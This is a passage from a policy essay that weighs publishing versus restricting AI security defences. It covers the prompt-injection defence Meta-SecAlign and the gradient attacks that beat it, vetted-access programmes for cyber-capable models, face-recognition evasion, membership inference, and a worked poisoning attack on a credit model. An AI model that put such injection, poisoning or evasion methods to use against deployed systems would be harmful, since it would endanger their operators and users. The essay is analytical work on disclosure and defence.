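The argument about social habits only partly applies to tools that defend models. It applies to detectors for machine-written text, which help only if platforms and readers act on the results. It hardly applies to prompt injection, because a supplier can replace the model behind its agent for every customer at once. The new model is only a partial fix, though, because training makes successful injections rarer but doesn't eliminate them. This suggests that the weakness is fundamental to how language models work. Firms that run downloaded weights on their own computers also have to notice a new version and install it.

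Shevlane and Dafoe's point about evasion applies almost unchanged to Meta-SecAlign. The gradient search that often beat it is a more efficient form of the Grover trick, in which the attacker keeps trying until something passes.

Shevlane and Dafoe's point about who would discover a defence anyway makes their case against disclosure weaker for defences than for generators. OpenAI and Google had trained models against prompt injection before Meta-SecAlign appeared, so its publication probably taught them little. A small firm or a hospital would never have developed it. The Facebook example leaves out such organisations, which have the most to gain from a published defence.

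The comparison with software is also dated. More than 100 companies warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). If AI lets more attackers find and exploit flaws quickly, a defender who needs weeks to write and install a patch is in a worse position than in 2020. The difference between AI research and software may then look smaller, because disclosure has become riskier in software too.

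### Secrecy as a race

In an earlier model of secrecy from terrorism research, *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) examined when a government should release information that terrorists might use. They thought American officials had come to consider only the danger of releasing it. Of the 186 homeland security officials and industry staff they surveyed, 67% reported that the use of "sensitive but unclassified" labels had increased since 2000.

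Shapiro and Siegel distinguish three kinds of information. Organisational information concerns how terrorist groups work. General information, such as performance data for fingerprint readers, can help people find weaknesses that nobody knew about. Target-specific information reveals weaknesses that the government already knows. For general information, they model a race in which the government looks for weaknesses to protect and terrorists look for weaknesses to attack. Releasing the information can speed up both searches. They find that release is often the better strategy if the government can draw on the wider society's skills more effectively than terrorists can use what they learn.

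A simplified calculation, which is not the formal model from their appendix, shows the logic. Suppose defenders find a given weakness at a steady average rate d and attackers at a rate a. The chance that defenders find it first is d/(d + a). If publication multiplies the defenders' rate by k_d and the attackers' rate by k_a, the chance becomes

$$\frac{k_d\,d}{k_d\,d+k_a\,a}$$

which is higher than before only if k_d is greater than k_a. Defenders who search three times as fast as attackers win 75% of the time. If publication doubles their speed but quadruples the attackers', they win only 60% of the time, even though they are still ahead and faster than they were. The calculation assumes that whoever finds a weakness can repair it, which is doubtful for language models.

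One of Shapiro and Siegel's examples resembles an attack on a machine learning system. Researchers used public data to study the fingerprint checks at American borders, and found that terrorists could get past them by making their prints harder to read. The remedy was to scan more fingers when the prints were poor, and it worked even against people who knew about it. The researchers could not have done this work if the government had kept the data secret, but terrorists could have used the same data before the remedy existed.

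Publicizing information about a specific target can also help by putting pressure on its owner to spend more on protection. The owner of a chemical plant, for example, spends too little on preventing a gas leak from an attack because the owner would not pay the leak's full cost. Similarly, the published result of the gradient search against Meta-SecAlign encourages attackers, but it also gives customers a reason to demand further protection from firms that deploy the model.

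### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A mail company has trained a model that resists prompt injection and uses it in its own email agent. It is considering whether to publish the weights. Another 10,000 small firms run agents with no defence, and each expects to lose $2,000 a year to injections. If the company publishes, 5% of them will adopt the model, which will prevent 80% of their losses. However, 40 attackers who could not previously beat the company's defence will practise on the weights, and each will steal $15,000 a year from its customers. The net yearly benefit is

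$$N\,a\,\ell\,s-m\,h$$

where N is the number of small firms, a the share that adopt the model, ℓ the yearly loss per firm, s the share of that loss the model prevents, m the number of newly enabled attackers and h the harm each one does.

| Case | Losses avoided | Harm added | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $800,000 | $600,000 | +$200,000 |
| 3% of firms adopt, not 5% | $480,000 | $600,000 | −$120,000 |
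| The model prevents 50% of losses, not 80% | $500,000 | $600,000 | −$100,000 |
| 60 new attackers, not 40 | $800,000 | $900,000 | −$100,000 |
| Recipe only: 1% adopt, 5 new attackers | $160,000 | $75,000 | +$85,000 |

If everything else stays the same, publication does net harm when adoption is below 3.75% and net good when it is above. The other inputs are not really independent, because attackers who practise on the weights will also get better at attacking the small firms, so s falls as m rises. Publishing only the recipe does less good under the starting assumptions, but it is the safer choice if the company is unsure how many attackers the weights would help. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing several forms of release in this way, instead of choosing between publishing everything and nothing.

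The example also shows why a company's decision may differ from the best one for everybody. The small firms receive all the benefit and the company's customers suffer the added harm, so the company has a reason to keep the weights secret even when publication would do more good than harm.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Anthropic recently faced a similar decision about whether to publish attacks. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication carried little risk, and it let outsiders check the work. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run the code for an attack like the one on HAWK and see whether it recovers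 the keys. The AES result is a subtler improvement and takes more expert effort to check.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and rests on different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

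The answers to Shevlane and Dafoe's questions mostly support this decision. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so other well-equipped laboratories may find them too, and the methods will not stay secret forever. Until then, secrecy keeps the methods from criminals who could use them but not discover them. Defenders lose little, because a good solution already exists and they can adopt it without knowing how the attack works. They need the warning and, above all, time, because replacing cryptography across the internet is slow.

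Secrecy still did some harm. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report that mixed messages from government and industry left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. On December 2, the National Security Agency called for a faster move to new cryptography, starting immediately, while a separate government statement denied any "immediate and widespread threat", and cryptocurrency prices plunged. Outsiders could not check the attack to find out how serious it was, as they could with HAWK.

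Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, disagrees with the companies less than talk of a dispute suggests. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) appeared the day before the joint statement, which cites her in its support. She accepts that discoverers should disclose findings carefully when they threaten systems in use, particularly if people need time to respond. She objects to slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She also attributes the strength of modern cryptography largely to decades of open inquiry and peer review. The longer methods stay secret, the harder that is to reconcile with her view, and the joint statement gives no date for publishing them. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of Duality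 Technologies, which sells encryption products.

Green argued in July that AI had become good at breaking cryptography at about the best possible time, because the world was already replacing its old cryptographic methods (quoted in Willison, 2026). Defenders against prompt injection have no replacement ready. They would learn little from a warning without the details of an attack, and they would need those details to look for a remedy.

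## The case for giving checked defenders access first

A company with a dangerous tool can also share it only with selected defenders. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls this strategy differential access and sets out a plan for applying it to AI models that are good at cybersecurity. Such models find flaws in software, write code that exploits them and suggest repairs. Anthropic and OpenAI ran similar programmes in 2026. The plan and the programmes don't cover adversarial training, watermarks or other defences for machine learning, but part of the reasoning carries over to them.

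### Why restriction alone may harm defence

The institute assumes that a company can delay attackers but cannot stop them for good. Attackers may use open models that trail the best closed ones, steal a closed model or, if they work for a state, build their own. If the company has also refused the tool to defenders, the defenders will have repaired nothing by the time attackers have one of these models. The institute calls the result an "offensive overhang".

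The argument depends on timing, as a simplified calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose defenders get the tool in month t_D and need r months to find and repair the flaws it reveals, while attackers get a similar tool in month t_A. Attackers can then exploit unrepaired flaws for

$$\max(0,\; t_D + r - t_A)$$

months. The table sets r at six.

| Policy | Defenders get the tool | Attackers get the tool | Months of exposure |
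|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | Month 0 | Month 0 | 6 |
| Withhold from everyone until attackers catch up | Month 9 | Month 9 | 6 |
| Withhold from everyone for a year | Month 12 | Month 9 | 9 |
| Defenders first | Month 0 | Month 9 | 0 |
| Defenders first, but a hospital waits six months | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 |

Withholding the tool from everyone delays the exposure, and lengthens it if the company is still withholding the tool when attackers get theirs. Giving defenders the tool first removes the exposure only for those who get it early enough. The calculation also overstates the benefit of this strategy because it assumes that t_A, the time when attackers get such a tool, is fixed. An attacker might steal the tool from any defender who has it, so giving it to more defenders may make t_A earlier.

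Access restrictions have already hampered defenders at least once. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio, who says that staff at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, could not use frontier models while responding to a security incident.

### Choosing an approach

The institute offers three approaches. Under "promote access", a developer releases the model widely or encourages defenders to adopt it, which suits low-risk abilities. Under "manage access", different users get different abilities after different checks. Under "deny by default", only a few selected users get access, which suits the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would let a criminal group attack like a state.

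A developer chooses among them in six steps. First, it measures what the model can do. The institute suggests using the UK AI Security Institute's scale, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state), and counting the highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another is a 5. Second, the developer sets a goal, which should be specific. "Reduce flaws in open-source software" could justify admitting almost anybody, while "find flaws in existing open-source code" points to security researchers. Third, the developer assesses possible defenders and selects some. Fourth, it settles on an approach. Fifth, it plans the support it will offer, such as training or discounts, and sixth, it builds the technical controls.

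A defender's priority depends on its maturity and criticality. Maturity is how secure an organisation already is and how easily it could adopt the tool. Criticality is how much damage a successful attack on it would cause. *Keystone defenders*, such as Apple, Microsoft and the large security companies, are both mature and critical. *Low-maturity critical actors*, such as many water and power companies, lack the staff to use the tool. *Force multipliers* are independent researchers, academics and bug hunters, who are skilled but less critical. The institute would put the first two groups ahead of the third. It also expects force multipliers to be among the first to lose access if a model became more dangerous, because they are numerous and hard to supervise.

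A water company may need better-configured systems more than it needs a powerful model. The institute reviewed five attacks on infrastructure and judged that all of them depended mainly on poor configuration. The attackers who got into Colonial Pipeline in 2021, for example, used a remote connection that did not require a second proof of identity. For infrastructure operators like these, the institute would work mostly through suppliers and security contractors, who can use the model on behalf of many clients.

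Its four sample schemes show how differently the pieces can combine:

| Scheme | Approach | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerator | Promote access | Many start-ups and security vendors get early access and funding to build tools for critical infrastructure |
| B. Authorised researchers | Manage access | The model refuses most users' requests for exploits but answers researchers who have passed a check |
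| C. Rapid response force | Manage access | A small group of keystone defenders uses the model to find flaws in their products before release |
| D. Testing as a service | Deny by default | Hardly anyone touches the model, but its operator uses it to attack defenders' systems on request and reports the weaknesses |

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's first programme for its strongest models looked much like scheme C. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The company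 promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The benefit to everyone else depended on what the partners did with their findings. Anthropic at first restricted what the partners could share, but on May 18 it changed its position to let them warn others who might have the same weaknesses (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, Reuters).

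On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new organisations came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people, a strict test of criticality that an ordinary hospital would not meet.

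Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months of that announcement, between December 2026 and June 2027. If that is right, the April partners got a head start of roughly eight to fourteen months, while an organisation that first got direct access to Mythos in October would have a head start of two to eight months.

A head start is useful only if defenders can repair flaws as fast as the model finds them. In an early update on its scans of open-source software, Anthropic reported 6,202 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. Human reviewers had carefully assessed 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real, but more than two-thirds of the 6,202 had not yet been carefully checked. By June, Anthropic was calling verification, disclosure and patching the bottleneck.

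On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against hacking and some biological questions, and gave Glasswing members Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. Vetting therefore determines who may use that model with fewer safeguards. An attacker who got past Fable's safeguards would have much of the restricted ability without being vetted.

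In August Anthropic began offering the results of Claude Mythos 5's work without direct access to the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model directly, and that someone who receives only a patch or an alert can do much less harm. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can now have Mythos scan their own code, and security companies are building it into their products. This applies the main idea of scheme D to many more customers than the institute had in mind.

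Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered a general route to direct access since October 6. It previously covered only less capable models, but now has three tiers that include Mythos, and Glasswing members are moving to the highest tier.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started earlier and took the opposite approach, one closer to scheme B. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, together with $10 million in grants, according to Machine Herald (2026). In April it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that refused fewer security requests. Trend Hunter's *OpenAI Grants Verified Defenders Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026) reported that the company was expanding the programme to thousands of vetted defenders, which is a target rather than a count of defenders with access.

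The wider Daybreak initiative followed on May 12, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*. At that stage, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* described three levels of access: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks such as penetration tests, in which a defender hires someone to try to break in. On August 10, OpenAI reorganised these levels into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues, as the institute does, that trusted defenders should have the tools before attackers use similar ones at scale.

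The Blue and Red tiers differ more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI tested its models on sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. Poireault reports that the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members can use, completed 95%. Blue is meant for other work, such as analysing malware, so a defender who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable will often need Red, but individuals cannot apply for it.

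By the end of November, the standard safeguards on the newest models also applied in full to Blue members. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra refuses fewer requests only for Red members, and that GPT-6 Cyber requires both Red membership and a further approval. The table shows the tiers at the start of December 2026.

| Tier | Who may apply | Typical work | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | No default cap on users |
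| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | 25 users; review involves the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Fewer refusals on older or smaller models only |
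| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Neither company's programme page gives the number of members. The most reliable count is still the figure of about 200 organisations in Glasswing in June, when Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

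### How vetted access works

Vetting starts with an identity check. For Defense Access, an individual shows Anthropic a government photo ID and may have to take a selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI sends business applicants to Persona, a verification company, and then makes its own checks. A small organisation can do its part in an afternoon, but meeting the security conditions takes longer. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, which must be phishing-resistant from December 15. OpenAI told members to set up a physical security key by September 1, according to an email quoted in Liu's *OpenAI Trusted Access For Cyber's GPT-5.6 Daybreak-Blue Defensive Cyber Security Model*.

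The higher tiers require much more. To get Red Team Access, a two-person penetration-testing firm with no recognised accreditation and no recent public credit for finding a flaw must have been registered for at least a year. Both employees need certificates in offensive security, and the firm must supply a redacted report, work order or client reference from the past twelve months. It must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and controls on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews. Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems and independent research, such as looking for flaws that other companies pay outsiders to report. Working for clients requires a separate approval for each service. OpenAI excludes security services for customers from Daybreak altogether and directs such firms to a partner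 programme, which OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes as a way to reach other organisations through products they already use.

Once a user has access, the company controls what the model will do for that user. The institute prefers controls on cyber abilities in particular, where they work, because blunt controls such as a cap on the number of requests make the model less useful for everything. For instance, a classifier can recognise a request for an exploit and allow it only for authorised users. At both companies an administrator usually has to switch on access for the right people, and OpenAI's controls are off by default. Daybreak Red also requires single sign-on, a central login system for the whole organisation. A small charity may have to leave this work to someone with other duties, whereas a bank will have full-time staff for it.

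Anthropic also keeps records of what members do with Mythos models, for 30 days by default, so that it can look for misuse. This may be the hardest condition for a small hospital or a consultancy, because the prompts could contain patient records, a client's source code or details of unrepaired weaknesses. The institute anticipated this conflict and suggested monitoring methods that reveal less, including some that work on encrypted data. Anthropic is preparing a version in which the records stay on computers that the customer controls, but it is not yet generally available. In the meantime, some customers who are already exempt from data retention can remain exempt.

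Finally, Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Members can also lose access through no fault of their own. After the June release, a US export-control order suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval. Losing a model can be harder for a small company that relies on it than for a large one, because the small company may have no security staff to fall back on.

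Cost is a smaller obstacle than it was in the spring. Anthropic planned to charge members $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.2 starts at $8. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, plus training and technical help. The checks may still let attackers through, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect them to prevent all misuse.

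### What carries over to defences for machine learning

All these controls except the identity check depend on the model staying on the company's computers. Users send requests and receive answers, so the company can refuse a request, record it or close the account. The same is true of any defence for machine learning run as a service, such as a safeguard classifier or a watermark detector. Google, for example, could restore the waiting list for its SynthID detector at any time.

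Publishing a training method is irreversible. Once Chen and colleagues had explained how they trained Meta-SecAlign, anyone could copy the method, and later identity checks could not change that. Weights are almost as hard to recall. The identity form that people fill in to download Meta-SecAlign resembles the first stage of vetting, but the later stages are missing. Meta cannot see how people use the weights on their own computers or disable those copies.

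A developer could still give checked defenders access first and publish later, as the Grover team did with its largest model. But a head start probably helps defenders less here than in software security. A flaw that a Glasswing partner repairs in May is still repaired when attackers get a similar model in December. A firm that spends the same months installing a model trained against prompt injection makes attacks rarer, but attackers who later get the weights can search for wordings that still work, so r in the calculation above has no natural end.

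The reason for vetting is weaker too. Mythos can help someone break into a computer, whereas a model that ignores planted instructions does little harm by itself. Its release helps attackers mainly by letting them practise on the model before they attack firms that use it. A strict check would hinder that practice, but it would also exclude many of the small firms that have no other defence, as well as protesters who want to alter a photograph without giving their name.

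Scheme D may transfer best. Google has already automated the search for text that hijacks Gemini. A company with such a program could run it against other firms' agents and tell each firm which attacks succeeded, without sharing the program or publishing any weights. The firms would have to trust the tester with access to their agents. Those that rent their models could not retrain them, but they could still restrict what their agents are allowed to do or pass the results to the model's supplier.

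## The case that defences serve whoever runs the system

The case for vetted access treats an organisation that protects its own systems as a defender. In a 2020 paper, Albert and colleagues, including Bruce Schneier and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft, consider the people on whom such an organisation uses its systems. They argue that hardening a system (making it resist attacks) strengthens whoever runs it. The people subject to the system seldom had a say in how it was built and may have good reasons to attack it. In 2019 DARPA, the research arm of the US Department of Defense, announced a challenge to make machine learning "safe and incapable of being deceived". Albert and colleagues complain that DARPA never said whom it should be safe from.

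Their main example is face recognition, which employers, landlords and the police use on people with less power. They borrow the idea of legibility from James C. Scott, who studied how states turned local customs of naming and land ownership into standard records that officials could read centrally. Face recognition makes a crowd legible on a scale that no team of officers could match. Opting out can be hard. Clearview AI, which collects photographs from the public internet to identify strangers, required people to send a picture of their government identification to opt out.

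### Winner's bridges and Rogaway's cryptography

The idea that a technical design can favour one group over another owes much to the political theorist Langdon Winner. In a 1980 essay he described the bridges over Long Island's parkways, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly built too low for buses in order to keep poor and black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Albert and colleagues repeat the story cautiously and cite an article that lists it among "urban legends" in its title.

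*Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) traces the story of Robert Moses's low bridges to two interviews in a 1974 biography of Moses. Joerges found that American parkways barred buses and trucks anyway, and that a railway and ordinary roads also crossed Long Island. If he is right, a traffic rule kept the buses out and the height of the bridges added little. Winner's general point can hold without its best example. The correction still matters for machine learning, because a robust face recognition model may unlock its owner's phone or identify a demonstrator in a crowd, depending on who runs it and what the rules allow.

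Rogaway (2015) made a similar argument about his own field in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, writing that "cryptography rearranges power." Ordinary encryption tends to help the weak, because a person with few resources can use it to keep a message secret even from a state. But a film company can use the same mathematics to lock a film inside a device that the customer cannot open.

His criticism of differential privacy comes closest to the subject of defences for machine learning. Differential privacy adds randomness to a program so that its output depends very little on any one person's record. Formally,

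$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

where M is the program, D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one person's record, S is any set of possible outputs, and ε is a small number that sets the strength of the protection. Rogaway objects that this way of stating the problem makes the organisation that holds the data the good guy and the person who queries it the adversary. The history of data breaches suggests to him that the holder is the greater threat. Ilya Mironov, an expert on the method, told him that the roles are not fixed. A company can treat its own analysts as adversaries, and in one version everybody keeps their own data. Rogaway accepted this but expected that organisations would almost always choose to hold the data centrally.

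Adversarial training similarly defines the attacker as whoever makes the model miss the correct label. If the model identifies faces, that label may be a protester's name, and training makes her best disguise as ineffective as possible.

### Finding out whose data a company used

Albert and colleagues give three examples of attacks with public value. One is membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A woman might use it to find out whether a face recognition company trained on her photograph, and so whether she could sue the company. Such tests often rely on the model's confidence, which tends to be slightly higher for records in its training data.

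Differential privacy is a defence against this test. Suppose she starts at even odds that the company used her photograph. By the inequality above, nothing the model outputs can raise the probability above

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

which is 52.5% if ε is 0.1 and 73% if ε is 1. The company could truthfully advertise the model as private, and she would have lost most of her evidence.

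She may not have had much to lose, because the test is often unreliable even on an unprotected model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the language model OLMo 2, explains that a test may separate two groups of documents without identifying which ones the developer used. For example, if all the training documents are older than the comparison documents, the test may separate them by date alone. A negative result is also hard to interpret, because the model may contain evidence that the test cannot recover.

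People who plan ahead can get better evidence that a model was trained on their work. A novelist could write 1,000 similar nonsense sentences, choose one at random and publish only that one on her website. If a model later assigns it a higher probability than the other 999, the chance of that happening by luck is one in 1,000. Researchers have tried traps of this kind for text. For pictures, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) describes "radioactive data", images with imperceptible changes that leave a recognisable signature in any model trained on them. Neither method helps someone whose photograph a company collected years ago. Hardening the model takes away a clue that her photograph was used, though that clue probably would not have settled a court case.

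### Avoiding face recognition

The second attack is the adversarial example, such as the photographer's altered picture of demonstrators. Adversarial training removes the demonstrators' protection if it covers the kind of change the photographer's software makes.

Protesters only need to avoid being recognised, which *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) calls dodging and distinguishes from impersonation, in which the system mistakes one person for another. But they need a method that works on their actual faces. Most privacy research has altered digital images, and the physical methods often require special equipment or a pattern computed for one particular face.

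The results against commercial systems are mixed. According to *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of the field, flat accessories such as patterned eyeglass frames work less well on commercial systems, and software that looks for fake faces can detect them. Three-dimensional shapes that cover the face have done better, getting past two mobile systems and two access control systems in physical tests. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) presents a tool that computes a pattern to show on a smartphone screen. The tool was better than earlier methods at avoiding recognition in tests on commercial services and one real camera, but the user first has to upload a photograph to its server. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) tested printed patches only in a controlled environment. A street at night with several unknown cameras is a much harder test, so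 these results give a protester little reason to risk her liberty by relying on a pattern.

A protester is also in a worse position than someone who attacks an AI agent by email. She usually cannot test her disguise on the police system beforehand, and she may not learn that it failed until officers come to her door. Adaptive attacks favour whoever can practise, and here that is the defender, because the police can test their cameras against every published disguise.

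### Examining hidden decisions

Albert and colleagues call their third case model inversion, an attack that recovers people's private features from a model's answers. But in their example, the audit of a credit model, the auditor reconstructs the model itself, or at least part of its behaviour. Al-Maliki and colleagues list this separately as model stealing.

Some defences hinder auditors more than others. Inversion attacks can exploit the exact confidence scores that a model reports, so a lender might report only a yes or a no. An auditor could still submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's gender. A limit on queries would hinder the auditor more. Suppose that changing the gender would reverse the decision for 2% of applicants. The auditor would need about 150 pairs, or 300 queries, for a 95% chance of seeing even one reversal, which would take a month at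 ten queries a day. A lender could therefore give the people in its data some protection without shutting out auditors, but it would have to choose its defences with both in mind.

### The arms race

Albert and colleagues illustrate where hardening could lead with a four-step story about a surveillance state and a peaceful protest. They call it "not-so-hypothetical" and then concede that it may seem far-fetched. The table compares each step with the sources they cite.

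| Step | The state's move | The protesters' reply | What the sources document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses face recognition to suppress the protest | Masks | Press reports on face recognition in Hong Kong and China, but no source for this episode |
| 2 | Adopts methods that recognise partly covered faces | Adversarial clothing | Research papers on such methods, from 2016 and 2019 |
| 3 | Uses a public robustness toolkit from the Chinese company Baidu to resist the clothing | 3D-printed adversarial eyeglasses | The toolkit, released in 2020, and a 2016 paper on the eyeglasses |
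| 4 | Ignores faces and identifies people by their irises or their walk | None given | A 2011 paper on recognising people by their walk |

Most of the technology existed, at least in a laboratory, but the sequence of events was hypothetical. The paper cites no case of a state using Baidu's toolkit on protesters or of protesters wearing the eyeglasses.

The most important claim, made in the last step, is that resisting one kind of surveillance leads to a more invasive kind. People cannot change how they walk as easily as they can take off a patterned shirt, and cameras that analyse walking would also record everyone who never resisted. But the scenario does not show that the protesters' disguises caused the change, because a state that wants to identify people by their walk might buy the equipment anyway.

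The point that defences serve whoever runs the system is also a weak argument for keeping robustness tools secret. A surveillance state can hire researchers to harden its own system, so it is probably not among the users to whom publication makes the most difference. Baidu's toolkit could have helped the protesters too, since its paper's title describes it as a toolbox for generating adversarial examples. Publication could matter more to a small vendor that supplies landlords or shops and could not develop a robust model itself. Albert and colleagues direct their main proposals at vendors, adapting them from efforts to control commercial spyware.

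### Protective optimization technologies

The tools described so far help a person hide from a system or examine it. In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) proposed protective optimization technologies, which change what a system does. The proposal began as a criticism of research on fair algorithms, which usually relies on the company that runs a system to correct it. The company may not want to, or may not know whom it harms. A face recognition system that worked equally well on every skin colour would satisfy many definitions of fairness and still reduce everybody's privacy.

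Some of the people a system harms are not its users. Waze, a navigation app, sent so many drivers through Leonia, a New Jersey town near a bridge into New York, that the town closed its streets to outsiders for a time, which turned out to be illegal. Treating Waze's users more fairly would not have helped the residents. But the residents could change the information that Waze took in, for instance by making some streets slower to drive through.

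Kulynych and colleagues write the general problem as

$$\min_{x'}\;\{\,C(x\to x'),\;-B(\theta^*)\,\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*=\arg\max_{\theta}\,U(x',\theta)$$

Here x stands for the inputs the system would normally receive, and x′ for the inputs after people have deliberately changed some of them. C is the cost of the changes. U is the company's gain, and θ* is the system setting that maximises U given x′. B is the benefit of θ* to the people the tool is meant to protect. These people look for changes with a low C and a high B, assuming the company will keep pursuing its own interest. The company does not have to agree to the changes or even know about them.

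Their credit-scoring case shows how people might compute such changes. A bank's model rejects some applicants who have little money in their accounts but would have repaid. Volunteers want to correct this by taking out loans and repaying them, so that the bank learns from their example when it retrains the model. The volunteers must resemble the rejected applicants in other respects, and they can take only loans that the current model would approve.

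To choose the loans, a program adds each feasible application in turn to a copy of the bank's data and retrains a copy of the model. It scores the application by how much the errors for the rejected group fall, with a penalty for changing other applicants' results. It then builds a set from the highest-scoring applications. This is a poisoning attack, which changes a model by adding examples to its training data. Attackers usually poison a model to make it less accurate, but the volunteers want it to make fewer mistakes about a particular group.

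Kulynych and colleagues simulated the bank with a public set of 1,000 German loan applications, using 800 of them for training. Ten added loans, or 1.25% of the training data, reduced the number of wrong rejections in the target group by nine. The reduction fell to seven when other customers also took out loans before the bank retrained. But the bank approved more people who would not repay, and the increase was much steeper from the seventh added loan onwards.

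The simulation favours the volunteers by assuming they have the bank's training data, though Kulynych and colleagues argue that poisoning often works even if the attacker's data and model only resemble the real ones. In practice, someone also has to borrow real money and pay the interest. Kulynych and colleagues also doubt that easier credit always helps, since poorer borrowers tend to get more expensive loans and may end up worse off.

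### Defences that work as attacks

A bank has good reasons to guard against poisoning. Fraudsters could repay a few small loans to teach the model to trust a certain kind of customer, then default on large ones. If the bank screens its data for suspicious groups of loans, it may stop the fraudsters, but it may also discard the volunteers' loans.

Al-Maliki and colleagues call this problem "defense-as-attacks". Their survey covers uses of adversarial methods for social good, such as invisible changes to someone's photograph that stop an image generator from making convincing fakes out of it. They warn that adversarial training could weaken such tools, as could smoothing, which averages a model's answers over many noisy copies of an input. They also note that better models can unintentionally weaken such a tool, giving the example of Fawkes, which alters photographs of faces.

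The survey predicts that deliberate defences will have limited effect for now because nobody has found a highly effective one. This is an uncomfortable basis for a protective tool, which will keep working only as long as robustness researchers keep failing to find one. The survey also gives a reason to doubt how well the tools work today, citing an estimate that only about 60 of 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning tested realistic settings.

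Kulynych and colleagues also warn that if several groups use protective technologies against the same system, the groups with the most knowledge and money will probably influence it most. In lending, the most influential group might be a company that coaches wealthy applicants, and the people who most need help might have no effect.

### Objections and replies

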